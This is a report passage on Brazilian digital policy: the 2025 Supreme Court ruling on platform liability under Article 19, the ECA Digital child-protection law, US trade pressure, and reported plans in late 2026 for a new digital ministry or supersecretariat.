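Bitencourt reported that Brant viewed the government's nearly four years of digital policy positively. Although the fake news bill failed, Brant counted a Supreme Court ruling on platforms and a law protecting children online as successes.

The court ruled in June 2025 that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Platforms are now presumed liable for illegal content in advertisements and boosted posts, and they must act against the mass circulation of the most serious illegal content or be held liable for a systemic failure. For most other illegal posts, they can become liable after a user notifies them, without a court order. The court kept the court-order requirement for crimes against a person's honour, such as defamation, so that politicians and businesses could not silence critics with a complaint.

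The judges therefore delivered much of what the government had sought from Congress in 2023. The ruling is stricter on ordinary illegal posts than the bill Brant had presented, because a company can be liable after ignoring a single notice. It provides less supervision, since the court could not create a regulator. Opponents can fairly object that the court made rules on speech that Congress had debated for years without adopting.

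Congress did pass the children's law, known as ECA Digital, and Lula signed it in September 2025. It extends Brazil's statute on children and adolescents to digital services. Its requirements include reliable age checks for content unsuitable for minors and tools for parental supervision, and the data protection authority enforces it. In November 2026 Brazil presented the law at a global conference in the Philippines that discussed online sexual exploitation and cyberbullying, according to Secom's *ECA Digital* (2026). Child protection attracted cross-party support that the fake news bill never had, and it let the government establish duties for platforms and a regulator to enforce them without having to define disinformation.

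Brant also described how the government had resisted demands from the United States. In July 2025 the US had opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered Pix, the country's public instant-payment system, and its treatment of American social media companies. In 2022 Brant had hoped that the European acts would soften companies' resistance, but he had not accounted for the US government taking up their case.

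He defended "digital sovereignty", broadly a country's ability to make its own decisions about its data, infrastructure and digital services, and said it went far beyond regulation. He had raised the idea by 2022, in remarks on Brazil's data.

### A possible new ministry

Brant was still secretary when the review appeared in September 2026. Lula won re-election the following month, and a debate began about who should run digital policy in the next term. In *Soberania digital*, Görgen and Cravo (2026) saw the victory as a chance to build a system that could carry out the whole digital agenda.

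On 25 November, *Miriam Belchior ganha força para comandar supersecretaria digital de Lula* (Queiroz, 2026) reported plans for a "supersecretariat" under the president, possibly with the rank of a ministry. Miriam Belchior, the president's chief of staff, was likely to head it, and its priorities would include investment in data centres and critical minerals. The government had not formally created it or defined its powers, and parts of the government reportedly opposed it. Two days later, *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that Lula was considering a ministry to centralise technology policy and take over the state technology companies Serpro and Dataprev. The two reports may describe the same plan at different stages.

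The reported plans would partly provide the coordinating body Brant called for in 2022, at least for investment and the government's own technology. Queiroz did not mention the Secretariat of Digital Policy, and it is unclear whether platform regulation and information integrity would move to the new body or stay in SECOM.
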